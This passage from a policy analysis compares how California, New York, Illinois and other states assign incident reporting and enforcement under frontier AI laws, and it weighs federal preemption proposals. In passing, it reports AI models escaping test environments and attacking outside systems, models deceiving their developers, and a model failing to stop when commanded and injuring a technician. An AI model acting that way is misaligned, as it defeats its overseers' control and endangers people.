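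Illinois's clause covers compliance with "this Act", so read literally, it would treat a company that met the federal standard as also satisfying Illinois's rules on registration, fees and retaliation against employees, even if the federal standard did not mention them. Legislators probably did not mean to let a company stop paying its share of IEMA-OHS's costs this way. A court might read "to the extent" as limiting the exemption to subjects the federal standard covers, but those words more naturally refer to how well the company meets the standard.

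Illinois law also has a gap if the federal standard later becomes weaker. In California and New York, the office must revoke its designation of the standard, which ends the company's exemption. Illinois requires IEMA-OHS to update its website, but its law mentions only the company's own revocation as ending the exemption. A company could therefore argue that it may follow the weaker standard indefinitely. The better reading is that a standard exempts a company only while it remains on the agency's list.

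New York has the most sensible version of this arrangement. Suppose the company in the furnace example reports the technician's burns to a federal agency under a designated standard. New York requires it to send DIGIT a copy at the same time, which takes almost no extra work. Cal OES and the Illinois offices might see the report only if the federal agency shared it. Otherwise, their annual reports could omit the incident, and the Illinois attorney general would lose the direct access that legislators added to the bill.

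### Could an existing federal standard qualify?

None of the three offices is likely to have designated a standard yet. New York's clause (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026) and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. California's is already in force, but Congress has not passed a frontier AI law for Cal OES to designate.

Existing federal rules on cyber incidents are a poor substitute. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports within 72 hours, but it concerns cyberattacks on sectors such as energy and health care. It would not cover a model that injured a technician by failing to stop when commanded.

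The federal testing framework announced in 2026 is not a good match either. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Its voluntary status does not disqualify it, because the state laws accept guidance documents. But testing a model before release does not replace reporting incidents afterwards, so the framework does not meet any state's main requirement unless it also contains incident-reporting standards. Illinois would also require audits.

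Secrecy is another obstacle, because a state office cannot responsibly declare a federal standard equivalent to its own without reading it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding details of its AI testing framework in early November.

### Can the president override these laws?

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also sought to use federal broadband money to pressure states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

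The order did not itself cancel any state law. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president generally cannot create such a conflict just by announcing a policy. An executive order needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and Congress has not given the president a general power to set aside state AI laws. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid on a ground other than the order.

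One possible ground for challenging the state laws is that they interfere too much with trade between states, since developers sell the same models nationwide. The Supreme Court made this harder to argue in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's restrictions on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

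A free-speech challenge may be more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate some controversial kinds of content. An AI developer could similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California would reply that a framework mostly describes the company's safety procedures. A confidential report that a model injured someone is even less like the speech at issue in *X Corp.*, so the incident-reporting duties seem less vulnerable to this challenge than the publication duties.

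The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act. A successful suit against one law would not automatically end the other two, but the three are worded so similarly that the winning argument would threaten the others. California's and New York's laws both provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives.

The order also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have more legal force than the order, but only if Congress has given the FCC the power to adopt it. The FCC regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone services, and its authority over AI models is doubtful.

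Under a narrow exception, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a defence contract forbade a company to discuss a classified model with anyone who lacked clearance, the company might not have to report an incident involving that model to Cal OES. New York's and Illinois's laws have no such exception.

California and Illinois were quick to require uniform rules statewide, so cities such as San Francisco and Chicago cannot write their own versions. California's SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models.

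### What would the bills in Congress change?

Congress can displace state laws directly, and members have tried several times. SB 53 followed a failed attempt to impose a moratorium on state AI laws (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). In November 2025, Republicans tried again to preempt state enforcement (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

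In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most of the duties in all three state laws fit that description.

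Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). One safety group argued that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of its wording from the state laws but would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, register developers and write rules.

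In several ways, the bill is stronger than the state laws:

- Developers would have to report the theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably count.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately towards penalties of up to $1 million, and smaller frontier developers would not be exempt.
- Companies would have to give the Under Secretary unredacted copies of the documents they publish.
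- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would define a large developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which would make it easier to adapt the rules to more expensive models than to cheap but dangerous ones.

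BillTrack50 describes the bill as overriding state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. "New" could mean duties that states create after the federal law takes effect, or any duties beyond the federal ones, so it is not entirely clear whether the bill would override laws that states have already passed. Under the first reading, SB 53 might survive, but California could not strengthen it in those areas.

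If the bill displaces existing laws, Cal OES, DIGIT and IEMA-OHS would lose most of their AI work. Illinois would also lose its audit, although the bill contains a similar one. Registration and whistleblower protection are harder to classify because neither clearly belongs to any of the three subjects. PRIA's *HR9925* lists powers that states would keep, including general laws that do not single out developers, rules for people who use AI, and conditions on what state agencies buy. California could therefore probably still bring a case like its lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general consumer and nuisance law.

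State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries that companies send to the Commerce Department, and they would gain the power to sue for federal penalties and injunctions. California's attorney general, who now depends on Cal OES to pass on incident reports, would have a right to them. But a state could not start a case over a violation that the US attorney general was already pursuing, and a later federal case would pause the state's, so a slow federal case could delay state enforcement.

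Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block some releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell which state laws would survive.

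| Proposal | State powers it would end | State powers it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 House draft | Making or enforcing laws on AI model development, for three years | Laws aimed at other subjects |
| FRONTIER Act | Imposing new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | General consumer law, protection of minors, state purchasing; attorneys general can join federal enforcement |
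| Senate draft | State AI laws, to an unknown extent | Unknown |

None of these proposals had become law by 6 December 2026. As of September, the FRONTIER Act had only been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act without displacing the state laws, the states could consider designating it. Its 72-hour reporting rule and wider definition of an incident would probably satisfy California and New York. Illinois would be harder to satisfy because the bill requires audits of fewer companies than Illinois does. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $400 million on AI in three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal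 one.

### Should there be one national rule?

The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte argues that a uniform standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Companies release the same model across the country, so it makes little sense for them to follow three reporting deadlines and pay two sets of fees. If more states pass laws with different definitions, a developer could spend more time working out how each law classifies an incident than explaining what happened.

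So far, though, the patchwork of state laws is small, and the heavier duties fall on a few companies that can easily afford lawyers. A better reason for a national law is that it could do things the state laws do not. The federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and Congress could let it stop a dangerous model nationwide. A national law would also protect people in the many states that have no frontier AI law.

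The case for state authority starts with Congress's failure to act. When Newsom signed SB 53, he defended California's role "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A serious federal law would weaken that argument considerably, but not completely, because a federal office can lose its funding or stop prioritizing enforcement after an election. If Congress had also preempted the state laws, no state could fill the gap until Congress reversed that decision.

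Congress could avoid that risk by setting minimum duties and letting states add to them, but then developers wouldn't get the uniform rules they want. The FRONTIER Act offers a compromise by letting state attorneys general help enforce one set of rules. I think that is a reasonable trade if the federal duties stay as strong as the bill makes them, but a bad one if Congress weakens them and keeps the limits on states.

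The compromise bill sends federal reports to attorneys general who opt in, but has no similar provision for state emergency agencies such as Cal OES and IEMA-OHS. An emergency agency that wanted to warn hospitals or factories about a faulty model might have to ask its attorney general for the report, the reverse of California's current arrangement.

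## Are the offices ready to do the work?

Cal OES already runs a portal for AI reports, New York began registering developers in November 2026, and Illinois must take on several new duties on 1 January 2027. All three states can probably collect the filings, but it is less certain that they have staff who can tell a serious filing from a routine one.

### What does a reporting system need?

One yardstick is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which drew on systems for reporting aviation accidents, vaccine reactions and cyberattacks. It came out in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Its authors concluded that such systems work well when:

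- the agency has the staff and resources to review reports;
- reports reach the other bodies that can act on them;
- officials can easily change what companies must report;
- the form or portal is easy to use;
- agencies use the powers they already have to reduce harm early;
- regulators and industry both want to deal with the risk.

If there are five large developers, as the San Francisco Public Press counted, and each sends a summary every quarter, a state AI office will receive 20 summaries a year. Two or three capable people could read them all closely. Staffing a larger reporting program can be expensive. *The California Report* cites an estimate that mandatory cyber incident reporting will cost the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) billions of dollars over ten years, but CISA's rules cover companies across the country's critical infrastructure, so the state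 offices will have far less to read.

Responding to emergencies requires more staff. Keeping one AI specialist on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before counting holidays and sick leave. An emergency agency already has staff on duty overnight, but they would need to know which specialist to call.

Hiring does little to meet the last condition, a shared interest in dealing with the risk. *The California Report* notes evidence that many people fail to report vaccine reactions even when the law requires it. A company whose model weights are stolen has good reason to want the authorities involved, but one that catches its own model deceiving it may prefer to fix the problem quietly. Legal protection for companies that report could make them more willing to do so, but none of the three states offers it.

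*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists what happens after a report arrives as one of seven choices in designing such a system. Others include who reports and whether they can stay anonymous. The three state laws leave the handling of reports after they arrive almost entirely to the offices, so much depends on who works there.

### California: a working portal in a busy cyber centre

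California's Cybersecurity Integration Center, the unit of Cal OES that runs the portal, takes reports from developers and the public in the same place. This follows the advice in *The California Report* to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Cal OES provides a link and a QR code on its web page, where it also promises that people can submit reports confidentially.

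The web page gives no figures for staff, spending or reports received. Cal OES's first annual report could appear at any time in 2027, so for now outsiders cannot tell how many incidents, if any, the centre has reviewed.

The best-known incidents of 2026 don't show how well the centre works. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days of the Hugging Face attack, but none of these events triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

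The public learned the details of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators it let in. But those investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it, Mission Local reports. A state office would especially want to know this. The attorney general pursued that question using older laws and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo reports.

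#### Money and staff

Before SB 53 passed, legislative staff expected Cal OES's work under the bill to cost in the low millions of dollars a year. That estimate will be hard to check against actual spending.

The centre sends the legislature reports on its spending and activities, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists one for the 2023–24 fiscal year. The last of these reports, on 2024–25, is due at the end of December 2026, according to the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. That fiscal year ended on 30 June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so unless legislators extend the series, the reports will not cover any of the centre's work under the AI law. Legislators could still ask for figures on that work at a budget hearing, and they should, because SB 53's own annual report does not have to include them.

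The centre has also taken on other AI work. In August 2026, Newsom told state agencies to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program inside it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). The program will use AI to find software vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to attacks. Every state agency must also name an AI cybersecurity officer. The announcement does not specify a budget or staffing level for the program.

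This should help with some incident reports. If a developer tells Cal OES that its model is breaking into outside computers, the centre will have people who understand the attack and a contact in each agency to warn. Caroline Thomas Jacobs, the director of Cal OES and the state's homeland security adviser, said the program would help her office share information more efficiently.

But a cybersecurity analyst who is excellent at tracing intruders may still not know whether a company ran a good test of its model's ability to help make a biological weapon. Much of the material in the quarterly summaries will be about judging models rather than defending networks.

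The centre's older work is also growing because the federal government is doing less. According to the Governor of California, the Trump administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut CISA by about $707 million, or roughly 30%. Federal funding ended in late 2025 for a service that gave thousands of state and local governments free, round-the-clock monitoring. A small Californian city that loses that service may turn to the centre. If hackers attack a water system, the centre will have to respond to that before it reads a routine summary from an AI company.

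The centre must also finish an AI cybersecurity playbook by 1 January 2027, the day SB 53's duty to produce annual reports begins.

#### Can California learn from the reports it gets?

SB 53 follows half of the advice in *The California Report* on what companies should have to report. *The California Report* recommended starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because systems that collect everything can make serious cases hard to find. Agencies should then review companies' reports frequently, look for new kinds of risk and revise the criteria. *The California Report* also suggested that lawmakers consider letting agencies widen the criteria themselves.

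California started with a narrow definition but did not give Cal OES the power to change it. The staff who read the reports may be the first to see that the definition misses something important, but all they can do is tell the legislature.

That can still work. *The California Report* points out that California has amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. But people whose data leaks can see the need for such a change. Few people outside Cal OES will see the AI reports, so legislators will depend heavily on the office to explain what is missing.

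### What would California's November recommendations change?

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released proposals that would give the state much more to do. The Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

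- expand incident reporting;
- have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

Officials could use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026).

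Wider reporting could cover events like the Hugging Face attack, but it would bring Cal OES many more reports, and more difficult ones. Under the current law, staff can often sort reports by asking whether somebody was hurt. For a near miss, they would have to judge how much harm it could have caused.

The shutdown power would require even more of an office. Suppose a developer's model starts attacking outside networks on a Sunday, and the company insists that it can regain control within two hours. The attack may spread if officials wait, but ordering a shutdown may cut off hospitals and businesses that use the same model. The office needs to already have people on staff who can weigh those risks in minutes.

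Outside testers could do some of the technical work. Newsom has signed two laws that may help, and his executive order told agencies to implement them quickly. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws would let California use expertise it cannot afford to employ full-time. The state would still need some experts of its own, because officials with no technical knowledge cannot tell a careful tester from a lenient one.

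Most of the November proposals need legislation. Newsom has presented them as a blueprint for it, but his term ends in January 2027. His successor will decide how hard to push for them and who runs Cal OES.

### New York: registration first, staff to follow

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, giving large developers 52 days to register before the RAISE Act takes effect. According to EconoTimes, DIGIT must also handle incident reports from 1 January.

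Registration is easier for DFS than handling incident reports. DFS already registers and licenses financial companies, and checking a developer's address and owners requires no knowledge of AI. Its staff also handle urgent cyber reports from banks and insurers, so they will know how to log an incident report and chase missing details. But they will need new colleagues to judge whether a company's explanation of its model's behaviour makes sense.

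New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate team on 17 November. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit will enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, support her office's other investigators, and draft policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it. Hiring was still under way when EconoTimes reported the announcement.

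The unit does not need to be complete by 1 January, since nobody can violate the act before then and a penalty case takes months to prepare. DIGIT has less time because a developer could report an incident on the first day.

Phillips's background suits cases about misleading statements, which the Economic Justice Division's lawyers bring against all kinds of companies. A case about whether a company followed its framework may depend on whether it tested a model properly. To judge that, the unit will need engineers or outside experts as well as lawyers.

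The new unit also gives DIGIT an obvious team to receive any incident reports it chooses to forward. The two offices could share technical staff, because it would be wasteful for each to hire its own expert on AI deception when there may be only a few reports a year.

New York is best placed to change what companies must report, because DIGIT can add reporting duties by regulation. But New York agencies must normally allow 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a rule DIGIT proposed in December 2026 could not bind developers until after the act had taken effect, unless DIGIT used emergency procedures. The early reports will therefore probably follow the short list of items in the statute, and DIGIT will be responsible for asking good questions on its forms.

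Since large developers pay for the oversight, DFS has little excuse for leaving DIGIT short of experts.

### Illinois: several new jobs on one day

On 1 January 2027, IEMA-OHS becomes responsible for incident reports, registration, internal-use summaries and warnings from employees. Some of this resembles work it already does.

| New job | Closest existing work at IEMA-OHS |
|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Runs a 24-hour communication centre |
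| Register large developers | Registers radiation-producing equipment |
| Charge developers for oversight | Collects fees from nuclear plant owners for state safety work |
| Read internal-use risk summaries | Inspects holders of radioactive materials |

The last comparison, with radiation inspectors, is the weakest. A radiation inspector can measure a dose and compare it with a legal limit. There is no such limit for a model's ability to deceive its developer, and the company usually designs the test itself. An inspector's experience would still be useful, because someone who has spent years visiting hospitals and factories knows that a written procedure does not prove that anyone follows it.

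Illinois also needs expertise in two offices, because both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general must review every incident report. If IEMA-OHS hires the technical staff and the attorney general relies on them, the state will save money, but the second review will add less. The attorney general's lawyers could focus on whether a report matches the company's public statements, which they can judge themselves, and ask IEMA-OHS about the engineering.

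Money should be less of a problem than timing. IEMA-OHS can bill large developers for the current year's estimated costs before the year ends. But it has to know who the developers are before it can bill them, and the first incident report could arrive before the first payment.

Because Illinois's framework and audit duties start only in 2028, IEMA-OHS could spend 2027 getting incident reports and registration right.

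A few checks on 1 January will show whether the offices have the basics in place. A developer should be able to find a disclosure form and a way to report an incident to both offices. A member of the public should be able to find a reporting channel, which the act requires, and an employee should be able to find out where to send a warning.

### What do outside experts recommend?

In their Carnegie study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California should get the sorting of incident information right from the start. They also want the state to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organisations and methods that can test a company's safety claims. The two recommendations are connected, because an office that cannot test a claim, or find somebody who can, has little basis for deciding which reports are serious.

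A sensible office would first ask whether anyone is still in danger, and then whether other companies' models might fail in the same way. The second question is easy to overlook because each report comes from a single company. But *The California Report* notes that different developers' models often share weaknesses, and that methods for getting past one model's safeguards often work on others. It suggests letting agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers. An office that never compared reports from different companies would miss much of their value.

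John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports disclosure. His *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie study takes much the same view of SB 53.

California's November proposals, which would have the state write baseline standards, are harder to reconcile with Bailey's view. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier AI and no institution built to do it. If that is right, a state that sets standards now may set the wrong ones, and companies may put their effort into passing poor tests. The two positions are not strictly incompatible, since the state could revise its standards later.

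California's panel could reply that waiting is risky too. In 2026, AI models repeatedly escaped their testing environments and attacked outside systems while companies were following standards they had written themselves. A state could set a rough containment standard, such as requiring a tested way to shut a model down, without measuring every risk precisely. The case for state standards seems strong for basic precautions like this, but weaker for deciding exactly how capable a model must be to count as dangerous.

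#### Who wrote the advice?

Three contributors to the Carnegie study have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, the office the study advises. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose these moves and say all three finished their work on the study beforehand. Another adviser, Mark Ghilarducci, is a former director of Cal OES.

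The study is also not independent of *The California Report*, the standard used here. Singer was a lead writer of both, and Cuéllar was one of the report's three leaders. The advice may still be right, but agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had written them.

States also compete with AI companies for staff. Cal OES recruited one person who had worked on the study, while Anthropic and OpenAI recruited two. The companies can usually pay far more than a state agency, and they offer access to models that state officials may not have. States will have to rely partly on people who prefer public service, and on contracts with universities and independent testers.

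#### Could the three states share the work?

The states could make better use of scarce experts by working together. *The California Report* recommends consolidating reports, because people tire of filing the same thing through several systems. California, New York and Illinois ask for nearly the same information about an incident, so their offices could agree on one form. A developer could fill it in once and send it to all of them by the earliest deadline. This would require no new law and would make it easier to spot a company that gave different accounts to different states.

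Sharing experts would be harder, but five specialists could provide round-the-clock cover for all three states, whereas separate teams would need about 15 in total. Only New York's law clearly allows its office to share reports with other states, so the simplest solution might be for each state to contract separately with the same specialists, who would advise each office on the reports it had received. The contracts would need strict rules on confidentiality and on working for AI companies, since those companies often want to hire the people best qualified to advise the states.

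## How do other states' AI laws and bills divide the work?

As of 6 December 2026, no other state appears to have enacted a frontier AI law like those in California, New York and Illinois. Several legislatures have considered similar bills, most of which would send incident reports to the attorney general, who would also have the power to sue.

| Bill | Who would receive incident reports | Who would enforce | Who would write rules | Stage |
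|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S. 3228 | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Talks between House and Senate |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Whoever the developer's own plan names | Attorney general | Nobody | House committee |
| North Carolina SB 735 | Attorney general | Attorney general | Secretary of Commerce | Senate committee |

### Massachusetts: one office for almost everything

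The Massachusetts bill has come closest to passing. Senators approved it on 24 July 2026 as part of an economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3228*, the attorney general would receive incident reports within 15 days, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and warnings from employees. The office would also publish the annual figures, write regulations, advise on definitions, and bring every penalty case. Only warnings of imminent danger, due within 24 hours, could go to another authority.

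Much of the Massachusetts bill's wording, including the name "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", comes from California's SB 53. The drafters seem to have started from California's final text and replaced both Cal OES and the Department of Technology with the attorney general. Massachusetts has its own emergency management agency, so they could have copied California's division of work.

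The bill would also cover more incidents than the three enacted laws. Theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt, as would a loss of control that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". That wording gives the state a good argument that an attack like the one on Hugging Face must be reported.

#### Outside evaluators would do the technical work

An attorney general's office may not have staff who can test a frontier model, so the bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and assess each type of catastrophic risk. They would also state whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report and whether its redactions were appropriate.

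This goes well beyond the yearly compliance audit in Illinois, which Massachusetts would require too.

The attorney general would oversee the evaluators by publishing standards for their qualifications, exploring licensing them, and receiving a written certificate of independence before each job. The office could also rate them. But the bill does not require anyone to send the office an unredacted evaluation, so it might have to rely on the public version.

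The bill's maximum penalties match those in New York and Illinois, but its list of violations does not include failing to hire an evaluator. A company that skipped the evaluation would have no report to link to on its website, and the attorney general could call that a failure to publish a required document. The company would reply that it cannot link to a report that does not exist. Illinois avoided this problem by listing a missing audit as a separate violation.

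#### Will it pass?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about the Massachusetts bill. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach and warns that frequent evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, likened the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart.

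The evaluations would take staff time, but the bill does not make a company wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Ryan notes that the state also could not use the findings to halt development.

The House passed its version of the package, which has no frontier AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the package since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). They could agree on everything else and drop the AI section.

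They also have little time. Any bill that does not reach Governor Maura Healey by 5 January 2027 will expire, and in November the House majority leader doubted that legislators would finish all 13 bills then outstanding (Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*). On 3 December, legislators still could not promise that every bill would reach her in time (Lisinski (2026), in *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*). Healey left the AI safeguards out of her original proposal, so her support is also uncertain.

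### Michigan: no duty to report to the state

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require each large developer to write a safety protocol explaining when it would report an incident and to whom. The bill itself would not require reports to any state office. A company could promise to tell the attorney general about every near miss, or to tell a federal agency only after a disaster, and it would then have to keep that promise.

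The attorney general would have stronger powers than in California, New York or Illinois in two respects. First, the attorney general could inspect, on request, the full version of any published document that a company or its auditor had redacted. That includes the yearly audit report, which an Illinois developer can redact before the state sees it.

The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction if a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk, even if the developer had not broken the law. But an office that received no incident reports might not learn of the danger in time, because it would depend on the company's published reports, employees' warnings and the news.

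Michigan's bill would cover a developer that had used $100 million worth of computing power on foundation models in the previous 12 months, including $5 million worth on a single model. A well-funded start-up with almost no revenue could therefore have the full set of duties, which it would avoid under the $500 million revenue test in the enacted laws.

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the bill on 24 June 2025. It had support from both parties but faced gridlock by that July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). The last action BillTrack50 lists is a referral to the Committee on Regulatory Reform on 18 September 2025. The bill will lapse when Michigan's two-year session ends this month unless legislators revive it. They would also have to change its starting date, which was 1 January 2026.

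### North Carolina: the attorney general and the Department of Commerce

SB 735, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Innovation Trust Fund* (2025), would require developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general alone within 72 hours. The theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own would count as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

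The attorney general would also receive a confidential copy of the report from each yearly independent investigation and a statement of compliance signed by a senior company officer. Companies would have to show the office their full safety protocols on request. An official reading an incident report could therefore check it against the company's safety protocols and the independent investigator's assessment of them.

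But the Secretary of Commerce, not the attorney general, would decide which models the law covered and write the regulations, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 735 (2025-2026)* (2025). The secretary would also run a fund giving grants to AI companies. An official whose department is trying to attract AI businesses might hesitate to impose safety duties on them, and the attorney general could do little about a model the secretary had left out.

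The bill's largest penalties would be up to 5% of the value of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 15% for a later one. If that computing power was worth $200 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, the same as in New York's original RAISE Act. These penalties would apply only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that hid a near miss might owe nothing under this formula. The attorney general could still ask for an injunction or damages.

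SB 735 does not seem to have advanced since its first week. LegiPlex's *North Carolina Senate Bill S735* shows the bill was introduced on 25 March 2025 and referred to committee the next day.

### Stolen weights under each bill

If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, California, New York and Illinois would not require a report. The Massachusetts bill would give the developer 15 days to tell the attorney general. North Carolina's bill would require a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. In Michigan, any duty to report would depend on what the developer had promised.

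### Why do so many bills choose the attorney general?

Other bills would also send reports to the attorney general. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a rival to the bill that became the Illinois Act, would have had the attorney general collect incident reports about both frontier models and chatbots. Legislators sent it back to the House Rules Committee on 27 March 2026. Minnesota's HF 4532 would send reports to the attorney general and let people harmed by AI sue, according to track.mn. BillTrack50 describes a separate Massachusetts bill under which the attorney general would receive reports.

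One likely reason is that every state has an attorney general who already sues companies, so a legislator can draft a bill without creating an agency or working out which existing one has the right staff.

Most of these bills never reached serious negotiations with a governor, the stage at which California's and New York's bills were changed so that incident reports no longer go to the attorney general. If the Massachusetts bill gets that far, its division of duties could change too. The number of bills that name the attorney general is therefore weak evidence that this arrangement works best.

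### How do laws on other AI harms divide the work?

States have had more success passing laws about discrimination, deception and harm to chatbot users. These laws deal with different dangers, but they show some other ways to divide the work.

| Law | What companies routinely report to the state | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Nothing | Attorney general |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Nothing | Attorney general |
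| Utah's AI Policy Act | Nothing | Division of Consumer Protection |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Yearly figures and safety procedures, from July 2027 | People who have suffered harm |

#### Texas: complaints, then time to fix the problem

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it bars companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to unlawfully discriminate.

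Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the office must provide an online form for complaints. After receiving a complaint, the office can demand information about the system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and monitoring. The frontier AI laws give no office a comparable power to question a company about an incident. State licensing agencies can add sanctions, such as suspending a company's licence, but only after the company is found to have broken the law and the attorney general recommends sanctions.

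Before suing, the attorney general must tell the company what it did wrong and give it 60 days to fix the violation. A company that fixes the violation and confirms this in writing avoids the lawsuit. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

This **cure period** makes sense if a company can correct a chatbot's instructions and compensate the few people it misled. It would suit frontier AI less well, because a company can't undo the release of a biological weapon or recover every copy of stolen weights. It might even encourage companies to delay incident reports, since they could wait to see whether the state found out and then file within 60 days of the warning.

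#### Colorado: the attorney general as enforcer and rule-maker

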